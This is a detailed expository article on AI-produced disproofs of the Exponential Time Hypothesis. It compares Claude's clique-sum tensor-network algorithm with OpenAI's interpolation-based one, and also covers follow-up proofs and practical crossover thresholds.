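A formula with four clauses, in which every pair of clauses shares exactly one variable, already has the shape of a clique sum with K = 4 and λ = 1:

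1. a or c or x
2. a or d or y
3. b or c or not y
4. b or d or not x

If clauses 1 and 2 form the top row of a grid and clauses 3 and 4 form the bottom row, then a joins the top two clauses, b the bottom two, c the left two, and d the right two, while x and y each join a diagonal pair.

To evaluate the R term, merge the rows. The merged nodes share the strings c and d and the linking bit, t = x ⊕ y. Each merged table therefore has eight entries, compared with 16 if it had to carry x and y separately. Take the top table at c = d = 0 and t = 0. The possible pairs (x, y) are (0, 0) with sign + and (1, 1) with sign −. For (0, 0), clauses 1 and 2 hold only if a is true, which is one way. For (1, 1), they hold whatever a is, which is two ways. The entry is 1 − 2 = −1. The other entries follow in the same way:

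| c, d | Top, t = 0 | Bottom, t = 0 | Top, t = 1 | Bottom, t = 1 | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The R term is 35. To compute the C term, the algorithm merges the columns and lists the values of a and b instead of c and d. The four sums of products are 9, 10, 10 and 16, which add to 45. The identity has a factor of 2 on its left-hand side, so the number of satisfying settings is (35 + 45)/2 = 40.

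A direct count also gives 40. Each of the four clauses rules out eight of the 64 settings. Eight settings violate two clauses, and none violates three, so 64 − 32 + 8 = 40 remain. The R term came out 5 too low and the C term 5 too high because each also includes combinations in which the copies of x disagree and so do the copies of y. Those contributions cancel in the sum.

The example cannot show the recursion that produces the real saving, because only two nodes remain after one round of merging and there is nothing left to simplify. It also has only one crossing, so the direction to merge is obvious for each term. In a large grid, the algorithm chooses a term separately at every crossing, and most combinations favour rows in some places and columns in others.

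### Longer strings, octonions and partitions

In the real algorithm, each edge carries a long string. Applying the one-bit identity to every bit would produce 2^λ terms for each crossing, enough to cancel the saving. Anthropic deals with this by treating several bits at a time and collecting many terms into one.

The octonions make it possible to treat three bits at a time. Their eight basic units can be labeled with three-bit strings so that the product of units p and q is the unit p ⊕ q, with a sign σ(p, q). With those signs, the identity for R and C holds when x, y, u and v are three-bit strings, again because terms cancel. The length of a product of two octonions equals the product of their lengths, which is possible only if the cross terms cancel in pairs, and this is exactly the condition the identity needs. For octonions, (pq)r can differ from p(qr), but this doesn't affect the argument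 because it uses only products of two units.

A λ-bit string splits into λ/3 blocks, so each crossing now has 2^(λ/3) terms, one for every way of choosing R or C in each block. That is still too many to evaluate separately, so Anthropic combines the terms that use C in the same number of blocks into one piece. This leaves only λ/3 + 1 pieces, but each needs extra bits to record which blocks use C. The record takes at most one bit per block and has to cross in both directions.

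Adding up the bits for one block gives the following totals over the two directions:

| Number system | Bits per block | Original crossing | R or C alone | R or C with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex numbers | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Quaternions (four units) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Octonions (eight units) | 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

By this count, the complex numbers increase the number of bits, the quaternions leave it unchanged and the octonions save one bit in twelve. The method can't be extended to larger systems, because Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that such product rules for sums of squares exist only for one, two, four and eight squares. The octonions are enough to disprove ETH, since a reduction to 11/12 in each round gives a running time of about 2^(O(m/(log m)^0.126)).

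Anthropic reaches its stated bound with a better set of pieces, whose existence is Theorem B of its paper. By Majdoddin's account, for every λ a fixed multiple of [x = v][y = u] can be written as a sum of pieces, where the number of pieces is at most a power of 2λ and each piece needs at most 4ρλ bits over the two directions, plus a term that grows like log λ. Here ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.707, compared with 11/12 for the octonions.

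These pieces use integer partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. For example, the number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Let p(h) be the number of partitions of h, where h is the smallest number for which p(h) is at least 2^λ. The pieces have labels s from −2h to 2h, and they add up to h! times [x = v][y = u]. Piece s needs roughly log p(2h + s) bits across the rows and roughly log p(2h − s) bits across the columns.

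The saving comes from how partition numbers grow. The logarithm of p(h) is roughly proportional to the square root of h, so doubling h multiplies the logarithm by only about √2. For example, p(1,000) is about 2^104 and p(2,000) is about 2^152. Since log p(h) is about λ, the middle piece, with s = 0, needs about √2 λ bits in each direction, or 2.83λ in total. For any other piece the total is λ(√(2 + s/h) + √(2 − s/h)), which is smaller. The original crossing needed 4λ bits, so the largest total is now about 1/√2 of that.

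### How repetition makes the exponent fall

One round of the algorithm starts with a clique sum on g² nodes in a grid. It replaces every crossing with its sum of pieces and multiplies everything out, which gives a long sum of networks, each with one piece at every crossing. For each network, it counts the bits that would cross between merged rows and the bits that would cross between merged columns, then merges in whichever direction has fewer.

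A short averaging argument shows that one direction always needs few enough bits. Apart from the small logarithmic term, each piece needs at most 4ρλ bits over the two directions combined. The row and column totals over all crossings therefore add up to at most 4ρλ times the number of crossings, so the smaller total is at most 2ρλ bits per crossing. Without the identity, each direction would need 2λ bits per crossing, so this bound is ρ times as large. It holds however the network mixes pieces that need fewer bits by row with pieces that need fewer by column.

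The number of networks is large, but small enough to list. A grid of this size has fewer than g⁴/4 crossings, and the number of pieces at each is at most a power of 2λ, so the logarithm of the number of networks is of order g⁴ log λ. The clique sum involves about g⁴λ/2 bits. For 3-SAT, λ is at least about 6m^(7/9) at the start, so log λ is negligible compared with λ. The pieces have to be this few because with 2^(λ/3) terms per crossing, the logarithm of the number of networks would be a fixed fraction of the number of bits, and the exponent could never fall to zero.

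After merging, each network has g nodes. Its edges carry different numbers of bits, so the algorithm applies Lemma 8 again to sort the nodes into a smaller number of balanced groups. This produces another clique sum with fewer nodes and longer strings, which the algorithm handles the same way. When only 2^18 nodes are left, it tries every combination of strings.

Majdoddin writes the recursion from the bottom up. If K_ℓ is the number of nodes at level ℓ and e_ℓ the exponent at that level, then

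K_(ℓ+1) = (s_ℓ K_ℓ)²

e_(ℓ+1) = (ρ + 3ζ_ℓ) e_ℓ + 3/K_ℓ

Here s_ℓ is the number of merged nodes in each group and ζ_ℓ is the allowance for groups that are not perfectly balanced. The term 3/K_ℓ pays for the bits that belong to the merged groups themselves. Anthropic starts with e₀ = 1/2, halves the allowance at every level, with ζ_ℓ = 2^(−ℓ−5), and lets the groups grow, with s_ℓ = 2^(3ℓ+18). The two choices go together, because an even split is more likely when each group has many members. Since ζ_ℓ halves each time, the imbalances add up to a bounded loss over the whole recursion. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

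| Level ℓ | log K_ℓ | Exponent e_ℓ | e_ℓ × √log K_ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.500 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 72 | 0.400 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 186 | 0.302 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 420 | 0.221 | 4.52 |
| 4 | 894 | 0.159 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 1,848 | 0.113 | 4.86 |
| 6 | 3,762 | 0.080 | 4.92 |

Each level roughly doubles log K and divides the exponent by √2, so the exponent falls like 1/√(log K) and the last column settles near a constant. With octonion pieces alone, each level would divide the exponent by only about 12/11.

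The last step in proving the bound in m is to use as many levels as the formula allows. K can be as large as about m^(1/9), so log K is a fixed fraction of log m and the exponent is O(1/√log m). Multiplying this by the 2km bits in the network gives km/√log m. The improvement over 2^(cm) is gradual because the number of levels grows only like log log m.

### Where log log n comes from

The bound in m is of little use for a formula with n variables and, say, n² clauses, so the algorithm first sparsifies such a formula, producing at most 2^(εn) formulas. Let Δ be the largest number of clauses in which any variable occurs in one of these formulas. Δ grows as ε shrinks.

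Applying the bound in m to each sparse formula would already disprove ETH, but each formula can have up to Δn clauses, so the exponent would be about kΔn/√log n. Anthropic reduces the factor of Δ to log Δ by building a different network, whose nodes hold variables instead of clauses.

That network counts by inclusion and exclusion, the method used above to check the toy example. It starts with all the settings, subtracts those that violate each clause, adds back those that violate each pair of clauses, and so on. Each term corresponds to a set of marked clauses that the setting violates. Allowing every possible set of marks would take too many bits, so Anthropic stops at about n/log Δ marks. Recording which of the Δn clauses are marked then takes only O(n) bits, about log Δ per mark.

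For a setting that violates at least one clause but no more than the cutoff, the additions and subtractions still cancel to the correct value, zero. A setting that violates more clauses than the cutoff gets a wrong value, so the algorithm uses parity checks to remove it. A parity check takes some set of clauses and discards every setting that violates an odd number of them. Satisfying settings violate none, so they always pass.

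Anthropic draws the checks from an explicit family. For each bad setting, meaning one that violates many clauses, at least a quarter of the checks in the family discard it. By averaging, some check discards at least a quarter of all the bad settings that remain. There are at most 2^n bad settings at the start, so choosing such a check about 2.4n times in a row removes them all. The checks are also sparse, which keeps their contribution to the network small.

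According to Majdoddin, the resulting network has O(kn log Δ) bits in total, compared with 2kΔn for the clause network. The algorithm evaluates it with the same recursion, but with K at most n^(1/17). The exponent keeps the same form because log K is still a fixed fraction of log n. Each sparse formula takes time 2^(O(ekn log Δ)), where e is O(1/√log n).

The last parameter to choose is ε. If it is about 1/√log n, the 2^(εn) sparse formulas add no more to the exponent than the recursion does. Anthropic cites the 2006 version of the sparsification lemma by Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi, in which Δ is at most (k/ε)^(O(k)). With this ε, log Δ is O(k log log n). Multiplying k log log n by the 1/√log n from the recursion and the kn from the size of the network gives the theorem's exponent, k²n log log n/√log n.

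### Recovering the count

Every step keeps the sum exact, because all the tables contain integers and the identity has no error term. The pieces for a crossing add up to the original factor times a known whole number, which is 2 in the toy example, a power of 2 with the octonions and h! with partitions. The algorithm adds the values of all the merged networks and divides by the product of these numbers to get the clique sum. For a formula with few clauses, the clique sum is the number of satisfying settings. For a general formula, the algorithm adds the counts for the sparse formulas, no two of which may share a satisfying setting.

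The tables can hold any integers, so the same recursion also solves related problems. Majdoddin points out that it can find, for every j, how many settings meet exactly j clauses. One way is to give a clause the weight 100 when a setting meets it and 1 when it does not. For the four-clause formula, the sum is 4,016,080,000. Its digits, read in pairs, show that 40 settings meet all four clauses, 16 meet exactly three, eight meet exactly two and none meets fewer. Larger formulas need a larger weight to keep the counts from overlapping. Counting this way gives a subexponential algorithm for Max-3-SAT, the problem of meeting as many clauses as possible, when the number of clauses is proportional to n. The algorithm does not extend to formulas with many more clauses, because sparsification preserves only the settings that meet every clause.

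Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, use Lemma 8 and the bound in m to handle arbitrary conditions, not only three-variable clauses. Each condition is given by a small circuit and can involve up to n^(9/10) variables, as long as the average variable appears in a bounded number of conditions. They need this generality to simulate a nondeterministic Turing machine, an idealised computer that may guess at each step. The standard translation of t steps of such a machine into 3-SAT needs about t log t variables, so the 3-SAT bound becomes 2^(O(t√log t)), which is worse than trying all the guesses. By dividing the computation into long blocks and treating each block as one condition, they simulate the machine without guessing in time 2^(O(t/√log t)).

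### The step that earlier methods lacked

Researchers already knew how to turn counting problems into tensor networks and had two general ways to contract those networks. Neither method could make the exponent tend to zero on a clique sum, however well it was implemented.

One way is to merge the nodes in a fixed order until a single number remains. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas studied this model, in which the order of merging forms a tree. Whatever the order, at some point a merged table covers between a third and two thirds of the K nodes. At least about 2K²/9 edges then lead out of it, and the table needs an entry for every combination of strings on those edges. The clique sum has about K²/2 edges, so the number of steps is at least 2 raised to 4/9 of the total number of bits. Majdoddin notes that Anthropic derives this lower bound in an appendix.

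The other way is to write the whole sum as a sum of products, each with one factor for every table. The smallest number of products is the tensor's rank, and its asymptotic rank measures how the rank grows when many copies of the tensor are multiplied together. Fast matrix multiplication uses this method. For a clique sum, however, splitting the nodes into two equal halves leaves K²/4 edges between them, and each edge multiplies the rank by 2^λ. The number of operations is therefore at least 2 to the power of about half the number of bits, and the same limit holds for asymptotic rank. Asymptotic rank describes a limit on earlier methods, and no step of the recursion in Anthropic's argument relies on a bound for it.

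Claude's algorithm combines the two approaches. Like a rank method, it writes the sum as many networks with plus and minus signs, but it leaves each one as a network to be merged. It can then choose the order of merging for each network based on the pieces that network contains. Neither older method can do this, because a tree has to use the same order for everything and a rank method has no edges left to merge. Majdoddin calls the combination Signed Network Sums and shows that both older methods are special cases of it.

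The gain depends on crossings, which require two separate pairs of nodes, so it begins at four nodes. Majdoddin proves that with three nodes, signed sums of networks do no better than rank methods. With four nodes, both older methods need at least N⁴ operations, where N = 2^λ. A single round of Claude's method needs about N^3.83 if matrix multiplication can be made as fast as theoretically possible, and about N^3.93 with the best current bounds. As the number of nodes grows, the older methods remain at 4/9 and 1/2 of the bits, while repeated rounds of Claude's method bring the fraction as close to zero as desired.

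## Comparing Claude's argument with OpenAI's and with later simpler proofs

OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, proves almost the same theorem as Claude's, though the proofs are less alike. It gives a deterministic algorithm that, for every fixed k, counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) up to polynomial factors. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n factor disappears, as it does in Claude's theorem.

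OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Dias and Lima write that the one in the main text uses polynomial interpolation and has a slightly weaker exponent, n(log log n)²/√log n. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm in Appendix D is the one that attains the theorem's bound.

### Changing the formula until it splits

Counting satisfying assignments takes much less computation when a formula splits into separate parts. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, an algorithm can count the satisfying assignments for each group with 2^50 trials and multiply the results. Hard formulas do not split this way. Dias and Lima prove that in a random 3-SAT formula with more than three clauses per variable, any division that leaves at least a third of the variables on each side almost certainly leaves at least a third of the clauses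 with variables on both sides.

The algorithm in OpenAI's main text gets around this by altering the formula. It introduces a number T and replaces each occurrence of a variable with a mixture of variables whose proportions depend on T. At T = 0, every mixture is the original variable. At certain other values of T, the altered formula splits into small groups. The total count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can compute it at those values and use the results to find the count at T = 0.

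Dias and Lima illustrate this with two clauses, (a or b) and (b or c), which share the variable b. Five of the eight settings satisfy both. In the second clause only, replace b with (1 − T)b + Tc. Since this mixture can take values other than 0 and 1, the clause has to become a polynomial too: "p or q" turns into 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. Going through the values of b and c gives:

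| b, c | Values of a that satisfy the first clause | Value of the second clause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 − T | 2 − 2T |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes (c or c), so the formula splits into two separate parts. The variables a and b have three satisfying settings and c has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. At T = 1/2 the total is 4, which lies on the same straight line but isn't a count of satisfying settings.

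To get from T = 1 back to T = 0, the algorithm also needs the slope of the line. For each setting that satisfies the first clause, the second clause changes at the rate (1 − c)(c − b). This mixes b and c again, but (1 − c)c is always 0, so only −b(1 − c) remains, which splits into a factor in b and a factor in c. Two settings of a and b have b true and satisfy the first clause, and one setting of c has c false, so the slope is −2. The count at T = 0 is therefore 3 + 2 = 5.

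Most of the computation comes from the derivatives. The formula splits exactly at T = 1 but not at nearby values, so each derivative has to be broken into terms that do split. Higher derivatives involve more variables at once. OpenAI computes them by inclusion-exclusion over sets of variables, and the number of sets grows quickly with the order of the derivative.

### Balancing three costs

Before interpolating, the main-text algorithm ensures that no variable occurs more than three times. It replaces each variable that occurs more often with several copies and adds clauses that make each copy imply the next and the last imply the first, so all the copies must agree. If the proportions in the mixtures are polynomials in T of degree at most R, the total count is then a polynomial in T of degree at most 3nR. With X different values of T, the algorithm needs about 3nR/X derivatives at each value.

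No choice of mixtures can cut every link between groups at every chosen value of T. A link disappears when the original variable's share of the mixture falls to zero. That share is a polynomial that equals 1 at T = 0, so it can be zero at no more than R values of T. With at most 3n occurrences, there can be at most 3nR cuts, an average of at most 3nR/X at each value of T. The number of derivatives needed at each value is also roughly 3nR/X, so cutting more links means computing more derivatives.

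OpenAI handles the remaining links with summaries. A clause may depend on variables in another group as long as it uses only a few numbers computed from them, such as how many of ten variables are true. That count has 11 possible values, compared with 1,024 settings of the variables themselves. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values, and for each one the groups are independent again.

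With r groups, the work at each value of T has three parts. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Work | What the algorithm goes through | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Sets of up to about 3n log log n/√log n variables | n(log log n)²/√log n |
| Summaries | About n/(r log n) summaries, each worth up to order log n bits | n/r |
| Counting within a group | Settings of at most 2n/r variables | n/r |

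OpenAI sets r to about √log n/(log log n)², which makes all three exponents equal. The fraction of the variables in each group then shrinks as n grows, so the running time is subexponential. The hard part of the proof is constructing, for every formula, mixtures that achieve these numbers at about log n/log log n values of T.

This version works best when the formula has few clauses. A formula with many clauses must first be sparsified, and the sparse formulas still contain variables that occur often. Replacing those with copies adds many new variables, which raises the exponent for general 3-SAT to n(log log n)⁴/(log n)^(1/6). OpenAI recovers the better exponent by replacing the clauses with parity checks from error-correcting codes.

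### Appendix D and its tensor network

Appendix D starts much as Claude's proof does. For a formula with few clauses, OpenAI also builds a tensor network from clauses and equality tests, but it arranges the tests in trees and subdivides every edge, which affects only the constants. For a 3-SAT formula in which every variable occurs at least three times, OpenAI's network has 12m − 6n edges, and Claude's has 3m − n equality tests. For the five-clause formula used to introduce 3-SAT, those counts are 36 and 11.

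The algorithm then interpolates as in the main text, but on the network. It works with 64 groups and reduces the problem to many smaller networks, which it treats the same way. Once a network has no more than about (n + m)/√log(n + m) edges, the algorithm adds up all the combinations directly.

Two refinements improve the bound. First, Appendix D recovers only the remainder of the count after division by a large power of two. This is enough because the count is at most 2^n, so it equals its remainder when the divisor is larger than 2^n. The algorithm can then compute more derivatives at some values of T and fewer at others, depending on how many times 2 divides T. Second, Appendix D replaces inclusion-exclusion over sets of variables with an expansion in what OpenAI calls mode variables. Each mode variable has a weight, and the algorithm lists the combinations whose total weight stays within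 a limit.

The number of these combinations explains the √log n in OpenAI's bound. According to Dias and Lima, N mode variables of each weight and a budget of p give about

e^(2π√(pN/6))

combinations. At the top of the recursion, N = 6M/D and p is at least 24MD/u, where M is the number of edges, D depends on the value of T, and u is proportional to log(n + m). When the two are multiplied, D cancels, and the exponent becomes a constant times M/√u. For a formula with few clauses, M is proportional to n, so this is the n/√log n of the theorem.

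Claude's proof gets its square root from the partition numbers, which Claude uses to build the pieces for each crossing. Their growth rate is the formula above with N = 1. In both proofs, the saving depends on the logarithm of such a count growing like a square root. Claude's algorithm divides its exponent by about √2 in each round and needs many rounds to make it small, whereas in Appendix D most of the exponent comes from the top level. Dias and Lima calculate that the levels below add about 15% to the exponent if each network is 3/32 the size of the one above, which is the reduction OpenAI guarantees.

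### The arguments stage by stage

| | Claude | OpenAI, main text | OpenAI, Appendix D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Counting for k-CNF formulas | Counting for k-CNF formulas, k fixed | Counting for k-CNF formulas, k fixed |
| Object built from the formula | A clique sum, in which every two tables share a string of bits | A polynomial in T that equals the count at T = 0 | A tensor network with a polynomial attached |
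| Source of the saving | Pieces that let each crossing carry fewer bits by row or by column | Values of T at which the formula splits into small groups | The same kind of splitting, applied repeatedly to the network |
| Main tools | Octonions or partitions; balanced grouping | Interpolation with derivatives; summaries; error-correcting codes | Interpolation modulo a power of two; mode variables |
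| How the count comes back | Add the networks and divide by a known whole number | Follow the polynomial back to T = 0 | Find the remainder at T = 0 |
| Exponent for any number of clauses | n log log n/√log n | n(log log n)²/√log n | n log log n/√log n |
| Exponent when m is at most a fixed multiple of n | n/√log n | n(log log n)²/√log n | n/√log n |

Some apparent differences are only matters of presentation. Anthropic's title mentions 3-SAT and OpenAI states its theorem for k-CNF formulas, but both algorithms handle every k and both count satisfying assignments. OpenAI uses natural logarithms and Claude's bounds use base 2, which changes the exponent only by a constant factor. The copies of a variable can be made to agree by a chain of tests, a tree of tests or a cycle of clauses, and the choice makes little difference.

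The theorems differ slightly in generality. As Majdoddin states it, Claude's bound has an explicit factor of k² in the exponent, so the running time remains subexponential even if clause length grows slowly with n. OpenAI's bound leaves the effect of k inside an unspecified constant. But OpenAI guarantees that its algorithm needs only polynomial memory, whereas Majdoddin's statement of Claude's theorem covers only time.

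The main substantive difference between the algorithms is how they handle a network that is too well connected to divide. Claude's algorithm leaves the problem unchanged and rewrites each crossing with an exact identity, producing networks that are each a little easier to merge in one direction. OpenAI's algorithm replaces the problem with altered versions that do divide, then infers the original answer from theirs. An intermediate result in Claude's recursion is the value of a network that forms part of the original sum, while OpenAI's interpolation produces points on a curve, of which only the one at T = 0 is of direct interest.

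The methods also appear to have different limits. Majdoddin studies algorithms that, like Claude's, arrange the nodes in a grid and merge rows or columns. He proves that the exponent of any such algorithm is at least about S/log K, whatever pieces it uses at the crossings, where S is the number of bits on the edges and K is the number of nodes. Since log K cannot grow faster than log m in this construction, better pieces could improve Claude's exponent from m/√log m to about m/log m at best. To do better, an algorithm would need pieces that involve three or more merged groups at once, and nobody has constructed any that help.

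OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class that Majdoddin studied, so his limit does not apply to it. Dias and Lima found a different limit for the version in the main text that works directly with clauses. On random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, it needs at least 2^(c√n) steps for some positive c, counting all three kinds of work described above. This limit leaves far more room for improvement, although nobody has shown how to use it. The same method also performs badly on some very easy formulas. One example is a chain of clauses where each variable must be true if the next one is. Its only solutions are the n + 1 settings made up of a run of trues followed by a run of falses, yet OpenAI's clause method would still take at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps. Neither of Dias and Lima's limits covers the version with parity checks or Appendix D.

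### New pieces and familiar ones

Ryan Williams, one of the complexity theorists OpenAI recruited, thinks both proofs contain a piece that seems "radically novel", while most of the other components have traceable origins. The second claim is easy to confirm from the literature the proofs build on.

OpenAI's proof uses the sparsification lemma, which dates from 2001; a version that preserves the number of solutions appeared in 2014. Craig Tovey was already using cycles of implications in 1984 to limit how often a variable occurs. Dias and Lima trace counting through polynomial identities to Leslie Valiant's 1979 work on the permanent and mention Radu Curticapean's 2018 block interpolation as a more recent framework. Curticapean used interpolation to prove lower bounds on counting problems, while OpenAI used it to find a faster algorithm.

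The parts of Claude's proof have a similar history. Anthropic cites a 1999 paper on the algebraic structure of the octonions and John Baez's survey of them. It also cites work by Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas on merging tensor networks and by Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam on the rank of the tensors that such networks define. The identity for products of sums of eight squares is much older than any of these.

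The part of Claude's proof most likely to be new is the use of that identity on a crossing, together with the freedom to merge each resulting network in a different direction. Majdoddin's results for four nodes support this, because the combination already beats both older methods there.

The strongest candidate in OpenAI's proof is the family of mixtures. Interpolation normally uses known easy cases of a problem to answer a hard one, but here OpenAI had to invent the easy cases. It showed that every formula has altered versions that split into many groups, with few enough summaries, and that a small number of these versions determines the answer. Dias and Lima regard this construction as the central technical step of the main text.

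### What the simpler proofs can leave out

Disproving ETH requires much less than either lab proved. By the sparsification lemma, it is enough to solve formulas with m clauses in time 2^(m/f(m)), where f is any function that grows without limit, however slowly.

This makes several parts of the original proofs optional. Neither lab needed parity checks, which only improve the bound for formulas with many clauses. Claude could have left out partitions, because octonions alone give a subexponential running time. OpenAI could have left out Appendix D and worked directly with clauses in the main text. Each proof would still need sparsification and its own way of making a well-connected formula easier to handle.

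The follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali used this freedom, and Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity, approved of their putting simplicity first. Giving up the original exponents is worthwhile for readers who mainly want to know why ETH is false, because reaching those exponents takes a lot of extra machinery.

A sharper bound can still matter for applications. Fortnow notes that O'Donnell's paper mentions Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that T steps of a nondeterministic Turing machine can be simulated in time 2^(O(T(log log T)³/√log T)). The simulation that Strassle and Subercaseaux built on Claude's network lacks the (log log T)³ factor.

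On 28 November, a month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page paper with an "alternative elementary and self-contained proof". Because the proof is self-contained and about a quarter as long as OpenAI's paper, it is much easier to teach and to check by hand, and the result depends less on the labs' own papers.

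Mazor and Pass used OpenAI's ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions, turn sketches into formal arguments and help with the writing. They say the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. Their proof is therefore evidence that, within a month, people could understand the new area well enough to find their own proof with a model as an assistant.

The follow-up proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali disprove ETH with weaker bounds, so disproving it did not require the two labs to arrive at exactly the same exponents. The labs' proofs also share a more basic strategy. Both copy the variables, express the count as one large sum, and replace that sum with many sums that are easier to evaluate.

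### Whether the labs found the same proof

The case for calling the two arguments the same proof is stronger than their different tools suggest. Both count solutions, although deciding whether one exists would have been enough. Both sparsify the formula and use parity checks when there are many clauses. Both reach the same exponent, including its log log n factor, and lose that factor under the same condition. Appendix D even recursively breaks down a tensor network built from clauses and equality tests.

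The similarity goes further, because interpolation also expresses one number as a weighted sum of others. In the two-clause example, the answer was the value at T = 1 minus the slope at T = 1, or 3 − (−2). In the four-clause example used to explain Claude's algorithm, it was half the sum of the values of two simpler networks, or (35 + 45)/2. At this level of description, both algorithms replace one difficult network with a weighted sum of easier ones, some of which may have negative weights.

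But that description leaves out the step that makes each proof work. Many algorithms replace a difficult sum with easier ones, but none disproved ETH before October 2026. The hard part was finding sums that were both few enough and easy enough. Claude found them through an identity that lets two crossing edges share information, while OpenAI found them by changing the formula continuously until it separated into parts. Someone who knew only Claude's identity would still have to invent OpenAI's mixtures, which do not lead in any obvious way to octonions or the partition identity.

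The early stages of Claude's and OpenAI's proofs could probably be exchanged. Claude's recursion accepts tables with arbitrary integers, so it should be able to evaluate the clause network from Appendix D after grouping its nodes. The central steps are harder to exchange, because Claude's recursion has no parameter T to interpolate over and OpenAI's algorithm never requires a choice between merging rows and merging columns. Majdoddin's limit also suggests that the central steps differ, since it covers Claude's method and every improvement of its pieces but does not cover OpenAI's method.

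The labs found different proofs of nearly the same theorem, by the usual mathematical standard that two proofs differ if their main ideas do. The proofs can reasonably be called the same only in their overall strategy and their treatment of formulas with many clauses. Those parts also have the longest history in the published literature, so two models trained on it could have arrived at them separately.

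## Working out what the running time means

For 3-SAT, Claude's theorem bounds the running time by 2^(C · n log log n/√log n), where C is a constant that the O-notation hides. ETH fails whatever C is, but C determines how large a formula must be before the bound beats exhaustive search. For both labs' algorithms, that size is far beyond any formula anyone could write down.

### How slowly the exponent falls

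The bound beats exhaustive search once C · log log n/√log n drops below 1, with logarithms to base 2. The table gives this ratio for C = 1 and for C = 12, an example of a modest constant.

| Variables n | log n | Ratio with C = 1 | Ratio with C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.05 | 12.6 |
| 65,536 (2^16) | 16 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| 10^6 | 20 | 0.97 | 11.6 |
| 10^12 | 40 | 0.84 | 10.1 |
| 10^80 | 266 | 0.49 | 5.9 |
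| 10^1,000 | 3,322 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 10^10,000 | 33,219 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 10^100,000 | 332,193 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

With C = 1, the ratio is exactly 1 at n = 2^16, where log log n and √log n are both 4. With C = 12, it reaches 1 only near n = 10^10,000, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Multiplying C by 12 raises the required log n from 16 to about 32,300, a factor of about 2,000. Of this, a factor of 144 comes from squaring 12 to undo the square root, and the rest comes from the growth of log log n.

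Exhaustive search is also a weak baseline. The best earlier 3-SAT algorithm takes about 2^(0.386n) steps, and with C = 12 the ratio does not fall to 0.386 until n is about 10^97,000. Even with C = 1, n must be about 10^168.

### Thresholds for Claude's algorithm

Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm outperforms exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 variables. This threshold is so large because of the algorithm's recursion.

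For a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the running time is about 2^(6em), where the exponent e shrinks with each level of the recursion. If m = n, beating 2^n requires e to be below 1/6. Since e is 0.221 after three levels and 0.159 after four, the algorithm needs at least four levels. At the fourth level, the network has K nodes, with log K = 894. K can be at most m^(1/9), so log m must be at least 9 × 894 = 8,046, and the formula must have at least about 10^2,400 clauses. Majdoddin notes that Anthropic gives this condition in an appendix as log m > 8000.

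With five clauses per variable, the running time becomes 2^(30en), so e must be below 1/30. That takes nine levels, at which log K is 30,624 and log m is at least 275,616. According to Majdoddin, Szeider obtained the same figure. It corresponds to about 10^83,000 clauses, so at this density 10^10,000 variables is still far below the crossover.

Majdoddin also calculated when the bound overtakes the best known algorithms. He counted only the leading term of the running time, so the true crossovers are at least as large as these:

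| Formulas | Algorithm as Anthropic wrote it | With Majdoddin's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| m = n | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^417 clauses |
| m = 2n | 2^68,364 clauses | 2^1,551 clauses |
| m = 4.26n | 2^552,042 clauses | 2^10,766 clauses |
| Any number of clauses | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

The last row is so much larger because formulas with many clauses need the network with parity checks. Anthropic's inequalities allow that network about 16,300 bits per variable, compared with about four for the simpler network when m = n. In terms of the first table, a crossover at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables corresponds to a C of roughly 15,000.

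More careful accounting could lower these numbers further, but Majdoddin's limit on grid algorithms like Claude's means that none of them can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. He adds that both labs state in their papers that nobody is meant to run these algorithms.

### Szeider's number for OpenAI's algorithm

OpenAI's algorithms test their input and try every combination if it is too small for the faster method. The day after the announcements, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, published the size thresholds he had calculated from the parameters and tests in OpenAI's paper. The sharper algorithm, in Appendix D, uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The one in the main text does so below 2^(10^10) variables. Neither algorithm therefore uses the faster method on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

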